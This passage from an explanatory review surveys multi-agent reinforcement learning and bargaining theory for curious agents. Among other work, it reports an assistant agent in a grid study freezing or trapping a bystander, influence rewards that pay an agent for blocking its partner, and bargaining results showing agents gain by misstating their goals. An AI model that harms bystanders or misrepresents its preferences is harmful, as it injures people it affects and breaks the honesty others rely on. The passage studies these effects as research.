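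The method can learn from lost battles which actions tend to precede lower enemy health, and this may carry over to zero health, which it hasn't yet seen. An agent that learns only from a reward for winning gets the same reward of zero for every defeat, however close. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that this kind of generalisation drives the exploration, but they base that explanation partly on earlier studies of single agents.

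They compared the method with two versions of PPO for several agents, IPPO, in which each agent learns from its own observations, and MAPPO, which trains with information about the whole team. All received a reward of 1 for a win and nothing otherwise. The best average win rates reached during training were:

| Battle | Shared goal-reaching | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines on each side | 94% | 36% | 0% |
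| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 marines on each side | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 95% | 0% | 0% |

Peak win rates overstate how well a method does if its performance fluctuates. When Nimonkar and colleagues used the final win rates instead, the estimated chance that their method beats MAPPO in a randomly chosen battle fell from 94% to 86%.

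Methods designed for rare rewards did no better than MAPPO in the battle with stalkers and zealots. MASER, which picks intermediate goals from past experience, won 1% of the time, and LAGMA, which guides agents along promising past trajectories, never won. In their original tests, both methods also received rewards for partial successes, such as killing an enemy. Adding random noise to MAPPO's actions or network, or rewarding it for varied actions, produced no wins.

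The shared goal-reaching method does not have this advantage on every task. When the battles had random starting positions and unit types, MAPPO ended with a higher average win rate than the shared method for teams of five, though not for teams of ten. When several agents each controlled part of a simulated humanoid, the shared method kept the robot at its target for only about 3 steps in 1,000.

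The main limitation for curious agents is that a person chooses the goal. The agents share a policy network, so whatever one learns is immediately available to the others. The method doesn't help agents find a goal worth agreeing on, though it could help two agents that have already agreed on a difficult one.

### Bonuses for what is new to the group

A curious agent can find new outcomes by rewarding itself for novelty. If several agents do this separately, they may all explore the same places. *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2019) therefore makes each agent's novelty reward also depend on what the other agents have explored.

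Let f_j(o) be the novelty of observation o to agent j, for example 1 divided by the number of times j has seen it. Agent i's bonus for its own observation o_i is then a function of f_1(o_i), f_2(o_i) and so on, for all agents. Iqbal and Sha propose several such functions:

- **Independent:** f_i(o_i), the ordinary bonus for one agent.
- **Minimum:** the smallest of all the f_j(o_i), so that the agent gains little from places that anyone knows well.
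- **Covering:** f_i(o_i) if it is above the average over all agents, and 0 otherwise.
- **Burrowing:** f_i(o_i) if it is below the average, and 0 otherwise, which makes the agent continue in areas it already knows better than the others do.

In a *leader-follower* version, one agent burrows and the others cover. The differences are easiest to see with three invented rooms and two agents:

| Room | Visits by blue | Visits by pink | Blue's independent bonus | Minimum | Covering | Burrowing |
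|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Blue would go to room A with the independent or covering bonus, to C with the minimum, and to B with burrowing.

Iqbal and Sha say that any such bonus should approach zero for places that the agent itself knows completely, and should never increase because a place has become more familiar to any agent. Covering breaks the second condition, although they present all their examples as meeting both. If pink visits room C once more, the room becomes newer to blue than to the average agent, and blue's bonus for it rises from 0 to 0.5.

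Which bonus works best depends on the task. Agents should spread out when searching a large area, but they may do better to travel together in a dangerous environment. Iqbal and Sha trained a set of policies for each bonus on the same stored experience, and a higher-level controller learned which set earned the most reward from the task. In a grid world and a setting based on the video game Doom, this method matched or beat the best single bonus without more experience. An autotelic agent has no outside task reward to guide this choice, so it would need another measure, such as how many goals it has mastered.

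These bonuses are also based on one agent's observation at a time, which may not be enough to discover a cooperative goal. Suppose that in the landmark room the bonus depends only on an agent's own position. Once both agents have visited all six landmarks often, the bonus is close to zero everywhere, even if they have never occupied the first and fourth landmarks together. Rewarding new *combinations* of positions would solve this, but there are far more of them. With 100 possible positions, two agents have 10,000 combinations and three have a million. CMAE, a 2021 method that Nimonkar and colleagues describe, addresses this by searching a simplified version of the state space for rarely visited states and making them collective goals.

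### Bonuses for influencing others

A cooperative goal depends on what the partner does, so an agent might find such goals by looking for situations in which its actions affect the partner. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a reward for this to the one from the environment. Agent k's influence reward is

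c_k = sum over all other agents j of D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

Here p(a_j | a_k, s_j) is the probability of each action j might take next, given k's actual action and the situation s_j that j observes. The method calculates p(a_j | s_j) by replacing k's action with others k could have taken and averaging j's responses. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

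For example, suppose a purple agent either moves or stays still, each half the time. When it moves, a yellow agent goes north with probability 0.9, and when it stays, with probability 0.1. Averaged over both, yellow goes north half the time. If purple moves, its influence reward is

0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits

The influence reward would be zero if the yellow agent ignored the purple one. Averaged over many situations, it estimates the mutual information between the agents' actions, which is how much one agent's action reveals about the other's.

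Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which agents collect apples and each can gain in the short term by acting selfishly. Groups with influence-seeking agents collected more apples in total than groups of standard agents or groups whose agents could see one another's actions but had no influence reward. In Harvest, only groups with the influence reward learned anything useful.

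In one Cleanup run, the influence-seeking agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple. A second agent, which could not see the apple, could infer from the movement that one was nearby, so the movement served as a signal without a separate channel for messages.

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence is probably necessary for coordination, as when two agents handle an object together. The landmark room suggests an exception, because two agents with fixed, complementary habits would coordinate perfectly there without responding to each other's movements. An influence reward could discourage such habits, since a partner that always does the same thing cannot be influenced.

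Other bonuses reward effects on the environment instead of on the partner's choices. A 2020 method that Iqbal and Sha discuss rewards an agent for going where its actions change what happens to another agent, for example by unlocking a door for it. This comes closer to finding a cooperative goal, because the first agent enables the second to do something it could not do alone. LAIES (2023) rewards actions with meaningful effects on the environment, but according to Nimonkar and colleagues, designers must specify which parts of the environment count.

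### When influence harms the partner

The influence formula has no term for the partner's benefit. If purple blocked a corridor instead of pointing to an apple, and yellow turned back with the same probabilities as in the example, purple would still earn 0.53 bits. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others in uncooperative ways, although cooperation increased in their games.

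They also proposed a safer version that rewards only influence through messages. The listener learns from the environment's reward alone, so it can ignore messages that don't help it. In Cleanup, the best results came when the speaker's choice of messages was rewarded only for influence, not for apples. The listener's ability to ignore messages protects it from useless ones, but perhaps not from a speaker that is usually truthful and occasionally misleading. It also doesn't protect against an agent that blocks the way.

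Research on empowerment shows how such harm can arise without any agent wishing to cause it. Empowerment measures an agent's control over its future as the most information its actions can carry about what it will later observe. An agent that can reliably bring about any of four different outcomes has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If it is locked in, so that every action leads to the same outcome, it has none.

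Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extend the measure to several agents by treating the others' actions as noise. For a single measured quantity, such as an angle, their formula reduces to

E = ½ · log₂(1 + S/(N + I))

S is the variation that the agent's own actions can cause, N is the sensor noise, and I is the variation that the other agents cause. With S = 15 and N = 1, an undisturbed agent has 2 bits of empowerment, but only 1 bit if a partner adds I = 4. The agent can therefore gain empowerment by getting into a position where the partner's actions affect it less, whether or not this hurts the partner.

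Shah and colleagues simulated two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge and an elastic tendon joining their tips. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one down through the tendon. When the motors were about equally strong, the pendulums could swing upright together. But each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum, so the stronger agent would have had little reason to prefer cooperation.

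When one agent maximised the other's empowerment instead of its own, the assisted pendulum reached the upright position with motors too weak to get it there when both agents were selfish. The weak agent needed help to reach this goal. The agents in these simulations calculated their actions from a known model of the pendulums, so the results show which behaviour the objective rewards, but not whether learning agents would discover that behaviour.

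Helping one agent can still cost others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues trained an assistant to help a user in a small grid of walls and movable boxes, which the user shared with a bystander. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

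| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant was not rewarded for hurting the bystander. In some layouts, it parked on the bystander's goal after pushing boxes there, and in others it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it did nothing for the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-serving assistant froze the bystander so often because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing the bystander.

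These figures count layouts and do not measure how much empowerment the bystander lost. The experiment tested assistants, not agents looking for new goals. It is still relevant to exploration bonuses, because blocking a bystander usually changes what it does next, and an agent rewarded for influence would receive a reward for causing that change.

A natural remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that considered only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment. That share is far higher than in the main experiment, so the two sets of layouts may not be comparable. Rewarding the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. Yang and colleagues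 weighted both parties equally, but note that there is no obviously correct way to decide whose control should count for more.

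## Bargaining when agents prefer different joint goals

Two agents can share a set of signals and have the skills for several cooperative goals, yet prefer different goals. In the goal-coordination game, the leader's choice is final because the follower cannot make a counter-offer. Bargaining theory is about what two agents would agree on if both could influence the choice. Economists developed it for people and firms, and nobody seems to have tested it on autotelic agents.

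### The disagreement point and Nash's solution

Suppose blue and pink can adopt one of three joint goals, with these invented values:

| Outcome | Value to blue | Value to pink | Blue's gain | Pink's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 8 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Goal B | 3 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Goal C | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Coin toss between A and B, on average | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 12.25 |
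| No joint goal | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if the two adopt no joint goal. In the landmark room, it would be the reward an agent can earn from an individual goal. An agent's gain from an outcome is how much more it gets than at the disagreement point, and no agent has a reason to accept a negative gain.

According to Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, two rational bargainers should agree on the outcome that maximises the product of their gains:

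(u₁ − d₁) · (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the values of the outcome to the two agents, and d₁ and d₂ are the values of the disagreement point to them. In the example, the rule selects C. If a randomly chosen leader imposes its favourite goal instead, the result is the coin toss between A and B. Each agent then gets 8 or 3 with equal chance, an average of 5.5. Both would do better on average with C, but neither would choose C if it were the leader.

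The rule doesn't always favour a compromise. If C is worth only 5 to each agent, its product drops to 3 × 3 = 9, which is less than the coin toss's product. Nash explicitly allowed a fair bargain to be a lottery, even if only one side benefits in the end.

He derived the product from four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** no other available outcome is better for both agents.
- **Symmetry:** if the situation is the same from both sides, both agents gain equally.
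- **Independence:** if the agents would choose an outcome from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that contains it.
- **Scale:** the outcome stays the same if one agent's values are all multiplied by a positive number, or all raised by the same amount.

A less symmetric case shows how these lead to the product. Suppose blue has a good individual goal, so that its disagreement value is 5 instead of 2. Blue would now lose by accepting B, and would gain only 1 from C. The product of the two agents' gains is largest for a lottery that selects A with probability 5/12 and C with probability 7/12. It gives blue an average of 6.83 and pink 4.75, so their average gains are 1.83 and 2.75.

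The scale condition allows us to divide all of blue's gains by 1.83 and all of pink's by 2.75. The lottery then becomes the point (1, 1), goal A becomes (1.64, 0.36) and goal C becomes (0.55, 1.45). The two agents' gains add up to 2 under A and C and to less under B, so no available outcome has a total above 2. Nash imagined a larger, symmetric set that contains all these outcomes and in which no total exceeds 2. In that set, only (1, 1) satisfies the symmetry and efficiency conditions. The independence condition then requires the agents to choose the same point, the lottery, from the original set.

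In this example, blue values the three joint goals the same as before, but its better alternative alone raises its average from 6 to 6.83 and lowers pink's from 6 to 4.75.

The scale condition also means nobody has to compare the agents' values. If pink's values were ten times as large, C would still have the highest product. A rule that maximised the sum would switch to B, which would total 83, against 66 for C.

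In Nash's example of barter, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each on his own scale, so the larger number doesn't mean that Bill got the better deal. Two agents with many goals could trade in the same way, each helping with goals that matter more to the other than to itself. However, Nash assumed that the bargainers have equal skill and know each other's preferences completely.

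### Alternating offers

Nash's conditions describe an agreement but not how two agents would reach it. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed a procedure in which two players have to divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes its own proposal. They continue until one of them accepts. With each round of delay, a share keeps only a fraction δ₁ of its value for player 1 and δ₂ for player 2.

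Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when it makes the proposal, and y the share that player 2 keeps when it does. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

1 − x = δ₂ · y  and  1 − y = δ₁ · x

Solving for x gives

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁ · δ₂)

If both discount factors are 0.9, player 1 gets 53% of the pie. If player 2 is less patient, with a factor of 0.8, player 1's share rises to 71%. If the two factors are swapped, it falls to 36%. As both factors approach 1, the advantage of going first disappears, and patience matters more than who proposes first. Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount for each round of delay. In that case, a first proposer who loses less per round than the other player gets the whole pie, and one who loses more gets only a piece equal to the other player's loss per round.

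The same reasoning applies to the three goals if the agents can agree on lotteries over them. Suppose the disagreement point is again (2, 2), and every refusal reduces both agents' possible gains by a tenth. If blue makes the first proposal, it proposes C with probability 11/12 and A with probability 1/12. This gives blue 6.17 on average and pink 5.75, which is a gain of 3.75 for pink over the disagreement point. If pink refused, it could make the mirror-image proposal a round later, but the refusal would reduce its gain from that proposal from 4.17 to 3.75, so it has no reason to wait.

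A leader that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets 8, because pink gets 3 by accepting and only 2 by refusing. Letting pink make a counteroffer is therefore enough to replace A with an outcome that is nearly always C. As the loss from delay shrinks, the proposal approaches C itself, which is also Nash's solution.

Some evidence suggests that patience helps bargainers in practice. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, where buyers and sellers also take turns making offers. The study found that more patient buyers got lower prices.

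### Deals between agents with incompatible goals

In the examples so far, every joint goal gives both agents something. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) extends the theory to agents whose goals may be incompatible. In this model, an agent's goal is a set of acceptable final states, and each agent's role in a joint plan has a cost. The worth of a goal is the highest cost the agent would bear to achieve it. The agent's utility from a deal is this worth minus the expected cost of its role.

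Their examples use agents that move blocks between slots on a table. Picking up a block costs 1, and so does putting it down.

If some final state satisfies both goals, the agents can make a **cooperative deal**, in which they carry out a joint plan that reaches this state. They can use a lottery to decide who takes which role. A deal that both agents can accept exists only if the total cost of the two roles is no more than the total worth of the two goals, and the less costly role costs no more than the less valuable goal is worth.

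In one case, the roles cost 2 and 6, and the goals are worth 3 to one agent and 6 to the other. That leaves (3 + 6) − (2 + 6) = 1 to share. The agents split this equally if the one with the lower worth takes the role that costs 2 with probability 7/8. Its expected cost is then 2.5, and the other agent's is 5.5. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this encounter a compromise, because each agent could have achieved its goal at a cost of 2 if the other had not been there.

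In a **conflict**, no deal can achieve both agents' goals on terms acceptable to both. The simplest remedy is to toss a coin to decide whose goal to achieve. If blue wins with probability p, the product of the agents' expected gains is a constant times p · (1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. The product rule therefore always gives a fair coin, however unequal the stakes. Suppose winning is worth 10 to blue and 2 to pink. A fair coin gives them 5 and 1 on average. If blue always won, the total would rise from 6 to 10, but pink would get nothing, and blue could not compensate pink because agents in this model have no money.

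Even agents in conflict may have some work in common. In a **semi-cooperative deal**, they first work together to reach an intermediate state and then toss a coin to decide which of them goes on to complete its goal alone. An agent's expected utility is

U = q · (w − c_alone) − c_joint

where q is its chance of winning the toss, w the worth of its goal, c_alone the cost of completing it from the intermediate state, and c_joint the agent's share of the joint work.

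For example, two agents want the same block in different slots, but both want two other blocks swapped. Each goal is worth 12. An agent working alone would need 8 units of effort for the swap and 2 to move the block. If they toss a coin first and the winner does all the work alone, each has an expected utility of ½ × (12 − 10) = 1. If they first do the swap together, using 2 units each, and then toss the coin, each has an expected utility of ½ × (12 − 2) − 2 = 3. The paper gives 4 for this case, which omits the loser's effort on the swap, but its own definition gives 3.

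Agents may prefer a semi-cooperative deal even when they could achieve both goals. In another example, each goal is worth 26, and a plan that achieves both costs each agent 24 on average, for a gain of 2. If the agents instead do only the shared work, at a cost of 4 each, and then toss a coin, the winner achieves its own goal at a further cost of 10. Each agent then gains ½ × (26 − 10) − 4 = 4 on average. With these costs, the semi-cooperative deal is better only if each goal is worth less than 30.

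In a **multi-plan deal**, the agents toss a coin first, and then both work for the winner's goal. Suppose each agent wants to reverse a different stack of blocks and leave the other stack as it is. Each agent's goal is worth 10 units of effort to it. Achieving either goal takes 8 units for one agent alone, but only 2 units from each agent if they work together. Each agent's expected utility from the deal is ½ × (10 − 2) − ½ × 2 = 3. If the other agent were absent, it would gain only 10 − 8 = 2. Each agent therefore benefits from the other's presence, even though their goals are incompatible and share no steps.

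For two agents that prefer different doors, the most useful kind of deal is to toss a coin and both work for the winner's goal, because neither can open a door alone. This deal is also the hardest on the loser, which must help the other agent after losing the toss. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that agents keep their public commitments.

In this model, an agent either achieves its whole goal or fails. *Compromise in negotiation* replaces fixed goals with functions that assign a worth to every state, so agents can settle for part of what they want.

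### Reasons to misstate a goal

When the goals were worth 3 and 6, the agent that cared more ended up with more of the work. An agent can therefore gain by pretending to care less.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein give an example in which each goal would take 8 units of work to achieve alone, and one joint plan achieves both with a total of 8. Honest agents assign the roles by lottery, and each has a utility of 4. If one agent instead claims a looser goal that it could achieve alone with 2 units of work, it appears unwilling to do more than 2, so the other agent has to do the remaining 6. Only one state satisfies both the false goal and the other agent's goal, and it is the state the lying agent wanted. The lying agent gets a utility of 6, and the honest one gets 2.

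Agents can also gain by lying when their goals conflict. In another case with two stacks, each goal is worth 8, and honest agents agree on a fair coin and gain 2 each. If one agent falsely claims that it would also accept an outcome that takes less work to reach, its goal appears to be worth only 6. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compensate by raising its chance of winning to 4/7, which increases its real gain to 2.57. That chance makes the two agents' apparent gains equal, but Zlotkin and Rosenschein's rule is to maximise the product of those gains, which would give a chance of 13/24. The agent would still benefit from lying, with a real gain of 2.33.

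With goals A, B and C, blue can gain by lying only about its individual goals. If it claims to have one worth 5 and pink believes it, the bargain shifts in blue's favour just as if the claim were true. If both agents claim alternatives worth more than 6, no joint goal looks acceptable to both, and they end up with 2 each.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein looked for rules that would limit such lies. In one procedure, the agents know each other's goals but not how much the other values them, and each declares a worth for its own goals before they negotiate. If both declare a worth too low to justify acting alone, a strict rule ends the negotiation, while a tolerant rule lets it continue.

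Goals that need two agents always fall into this case, because neither agent can achieve them alone. The strict rule would block every deal. The tolerant rule allows deals but encourages agents to understate what the goals are worth to them. Suppose the roles cost 2 and 6, and the goals are worth 6 to each agent. If both agents are honest, each gains 2. If pink declares a worth of 2, blue has to take the role that costs 6 and gains nothing, while pink gains 4. If both declare 2, the declared total of 4 is less than the total cost of 8, so there is no deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that an agent would need to know a lot about the other to exploit the tolerant rule reliably.

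They found no procedure that makes honesty each agent's best strategy when goals are private, as they usually are between two agents that set their own goals.

### When the value of a goal is curiosity

No experiment has tested bargaining between agents that value goals by how much they can learn from them. What follows is inference from the theory and from how such agents choose goals.

An agent's partner sees their shared episodes but not what the agent learns alone or with others, so it can't easily check a claim such as "I have nothing left to learn from that door". The agents can therefore mislead each other as in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples. An engineer who builds both agents could avoid this by letting each read the other's training records, but separate manufacturers might not allow that.

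The values are also hard to compare. One agent's reward might be a change in its success rate, and another's a bonus for novelty. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that designers can convert their agents' utilities into common units, but there is no obvious exchange rate between these two rewards. Nash's product doesn't require an exchange rate, but it does require each agent's values to reflect its preferences between gambles, so that an even chance of 8 or 3 is worth as much to the agent as a certain 5.5. The simulated robot arm's rule doesn't establish this, because it only uses learning progress to set how often the arm practices.

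Some procedures only need rankings. In the *MiCRO* strategy, each agent lists all possible offers from best to worst. It makes its next-best offer if it has made no more distinct offers than its opponent, and otherwise repeats an old one. It accepts any offer it likes at least as much as the next one it would be willing to make. With the three goals, blue would propose A and pink would reply with B. Blue would then propose C, and pink would accept, since C is also next on its own list. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) extends the strategy to three or more agents.

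The two agents would settle on C without revealing any numbers. But they would also settle on C if it were worth only 5 to each, even though the coin toss would give each of them 5.5 on average. They could add the coin toss to their lists, but to rank it against C, they would have to know *how much* they prefer one goal to another.

MiCRO, a negotiation strategy that doesn't model its opponents, came second of 15 entries in a 2023 competition for negotiating programs. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report that their version for several agents beat the winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018. In this version, an agent makes a new offer only if every other agent has made or accepted at least as many different offers as it has. If it followed the most generous opponent instead, two flexible agents could keep making concessions while a stubborn third made none. MiCRO's inventors offer it as a test of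 whether the competition's problems are too easy, not as a practical negotiator. The competition keeps each agent's preferences fixed during a negotiation.

A curious agent's preferences change as it learns, and this may be the most important difference. A compromise that was best at first loses its value once both agents have mastered the goal. In an invented case, blue and pink start with the gains in the first table, and the gain from a goal halves for both agents each time they practise it:

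| Episode | Each agent's gain if they always choose C | Blue's gain if they choose C, A, B, C | Pink's gain if they choose C, A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 7.5 | 13 | 13 |

C is the best bargain in the first episode. In the second, C gives each agent only 2, while a coin toss between A and B gives each an average of 3.5. Taking turns gives them the same average without relying on chance, as long as pink gets its turn. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's theory excludes such arrangements because it treats every negotiation as isolated and doesn't let agents make promises about later ones.

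Real learning probably wouldn't follow such a simple pattern. Progress on a difficult goal often starts near zero, rises after the first successes and falls again with mastery, so the agents might need to stay with a goal for many episodes before switching. Practice on A could also teach them part of B, which would make B worth less to pink when they switched to it. But agents that practice skills again when they start to forget them, as the robot arm did, might sometimes return to old goals.

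The disagreement point would change too. If blue's bargaining position is strong because it has an interesting individual goal worth 5, that position will weaken as blue masters the goal. Once the value of acting alone drops back to 2, the best bargain is C again. An agent can therefore ask for more while it still has much to learn by itself.

Finally, agents can only bargain over goals whose value they can estimate. Neither agent would propose a cooperative goal that the two have never reached, unless it could predict learning progress on untried goals.

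### Negotiators that learn, and language models

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to train two agents to divide a set of items. Each agent knew only how much it valued the items itself. The agents could exchange proposals with fixed meanings and messages that meant nothing at first. Self-interested agents learned to negotiate fairly with the proposals but made no effective use of the messages. Agents that were also rewarded for the other's gains learned to use the messages. This suggests that the signals in the goal-coordination game, which also start without meaning, may be harder to learn if the agents rank the goals differently.

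Recent tests compare language models' bargaining with that of people or with a known optimum. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had buyers and sellers negotiate over a price, where both sides could accept anything between $225,000 and $235,000. When they could exchange only numbers, all the model buyers opened at $225,000. Two of the four model sellers opened at $227,500 to $228,000, and the other two revealed their lowest acceptable price early. Human negotiators opened near the middle of the range and reliably settled at about $230,000, the even split that Nash's solution gives if both sides value money in the same way.

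The sellers seem to have made the bigger mistake, because a buyer can sensibly start low, but the sellers left themselves little to concede. Some models also gave way very easily. On an index of how rigidly negotiators hold their position, people scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.04. But GPT-4o-mini scored 0.71 as a seller, more rigid than people, so the models don't share one bargaining style.

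*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites a finding that language-model agents are more inclined to reach agreement than people are, which makes outcomes more efficient but possibly less equal. It also describes experiments by Chen and Huang (2026) in which a model acted as the supplier and a person as the retailer. The model reproduced many patterns of human bargaining, but it behaved stably only when the experimenters told it the lowest profit to accept. That minimum is close to a disagreement point, which an autotelic agent would have to estimate for itself.

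*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested whether models discover trades that benefit both sides. Two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B between them. In the standard version, one agent valued each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and the other valued A at 1 and B at 2. The total value is highest, at 400, when the first agent gets all of A and the second gets all of B. If they split both goods equally, the total is 300, or 75% of the maximum.

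The agents negotiated in free conversation or had to use a fixed format for offers and replies. In a third condition, a program also checked every message against the rules before passing it on. Each condition had 30 trials per model:

| Model | Condition | Trials with an agreement | Average share of the maximum value, when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% |
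| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 100% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format, checked | 100% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 100% | 83.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format, checked | 100% | 82.8% |

Albayaydh and Zhao read the three negotiations recorded as failures and found that two had ended in agreements that their software had missed, so the agreement rate for Llama 3.1 in free conversation should be about 97%. The models reached agreement easily but gained little over an equal split. The comparison with 75% is approximate because the experimenters planned to vary the values between trials.

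Albayaydh and Zhao mention as a possible cause that training on human feedback can make models too agreeable, so they may concede early or accept the other side's view of what is fair. Agreeableness would also be a problem for two agents choosing between goals A, B and C with C worth 5, because C looks equal but is worse for both than a lottery between A and B.

Another experiment tested whether models state their values honestly. Three agents made sealed bids for an item, and the highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. Under this rule, no bidder can do better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to it. The agent that valued the item most, at 90, won every time with both Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.1. It bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one with Llama 3.1.

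Albayaydh and Zhao consider this their most striking result, but it is weak evidence of strategic lying. Llama 3.1's bids ranged from 75 to 100, so some were too high, and a bidder trying to pay less would not bid too high. The next-highest value was 65, so if the other agents bid close to their values, any bid in that range would have won at the same price. The model may simply have bid imprecisely when the exact bid made no difference.

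A third task comes closer to choosing a joint goal in a group. Three agents with private costs had six rounds to agree unanimously on who would do which of five jobs. They succeeded in one of 24 trials, and that assignment reached only 52.2% of the possible efficiency. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the strict message format and the small model contributed to the poor results, but they couldn't check because they kept no transcripts of this task.

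## Keeping to a joint goal after it is agreed

After two agents agree on a joint goal, they still have to pursue it until they reach it. The agents in the landmark room had no choice, because they couldn't change goals during an episode. Agents that can choose again at any moment, or that need hundreds of episodes to learn a joint task, may drop the goal before their partner is done.

### Why a curious agent would leave

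An agent that chooses goals by learning progress loses interest in a goal after mastering it. If two agents judge their progress from their shared episodes, they lose interest at about the same time and can drop the goal together. But if one has already practised the goal with other partners, it will want to drop the goal first. A pair can also lose interest too early, because its learning progress stays at zero until its first success.

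If two agents decide before every episode whether to keep a joint goal, even a strong preference for it won't make them both keep it for long. Suppose each keeps the goal with probability 0.9, independently of the other. The chance that neither has dropped it after ten episodes is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

An agent may also find a better goal partway through an episode. Suppose blue has a discount factor of 0.99 and is certain to get a reward of 1 from a joint goal that needs another 100 steps. That reward is now worth 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37 to blue. Blue then notices an individual goal that gives 0.5 in 20 steps, which is worth 0.5 × 0.99^20 ≈ 0.41. If blue can't do both, it gains by leaving, and pink can't finish the joint goal alone. If the joint goal needed only 80 more steps, it would be worth 0.99^80 ≈ 0.45, and blue would stay.

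One agent may get its reward before the other. Suppose a blue agent has to stand on a plate to hold a door open for a pink agent. If blue earns its reward when the door opens and pink earns its reward only after going through, blue has no reason to stay on the plate once the door is open.

### When a joint goal may be dropped

*Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) specified how committed an agent is to a goal by stating when the agent can drop it. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) extended this to teams. In its definition, an agent has a persistent goal p if it believes that p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p can never be true, or that its reason q for pursuing p no longer holds.

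Suppose two cleaning robots, blue and pink, have agreed to carry a heavy table to a meeting room, each lifting one end. They may stop working together too early even if each has the persistent goal of getting the table there and knows that the other has it too. Levesque and colleagues show why with two drivers in a convoy, one leading the other until the follower knows his way home. If the follower pulls over with car trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way, and drive on. In the same way, if pink puts its end down because a wheel has jammed, blue may conclude that pink has found the doorway too narrow, and leave, although neither robot wanted to stop. Even if blue would have waited, pink might not know that, and so might not dare to put the table down.

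One remedy would be to treat the pair as a single agent whose beliefs are the robots' mutual beliefs: each robot believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on. This fails when one robot discovers something alone. If pink measures the doorway and finds it too narrow, pink can't keep a goal it believes is impossible, so the shared goal ends before the two have agreed to end it.

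Levesque and colleagues therefore require something weaker of each partner, which they call a weak goal. What it demands of pink depends on what pink believes:

| What pink believes | What pink must aim for |
|---|---|
| The table isn't there yet but could still get there | Getting the table there |
| The table is already there | Making this known to both robots |
| The table can never get there | Making this known to both robots |

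The weak goals last until the robots mutually believe that the table has arrived, that it never will, or that there is no longer a reason to move it. A robot that privately learns the task is impossible may stop carrying, but it still has to tell its partner. A robot that only suspects that its partner has given up must keep carrying.

This persistence may waste effort, since blue could carry on while pink is on its way to say that the doorway is too narrow. Levesque and colleagues defend it by arguing that blue can count on being told if it is wasting its time, and that nothing would ever get carried if both robots quit at the first doubt. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) say that agents accept the overhead of acting jointly in return for a way of sharing work that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

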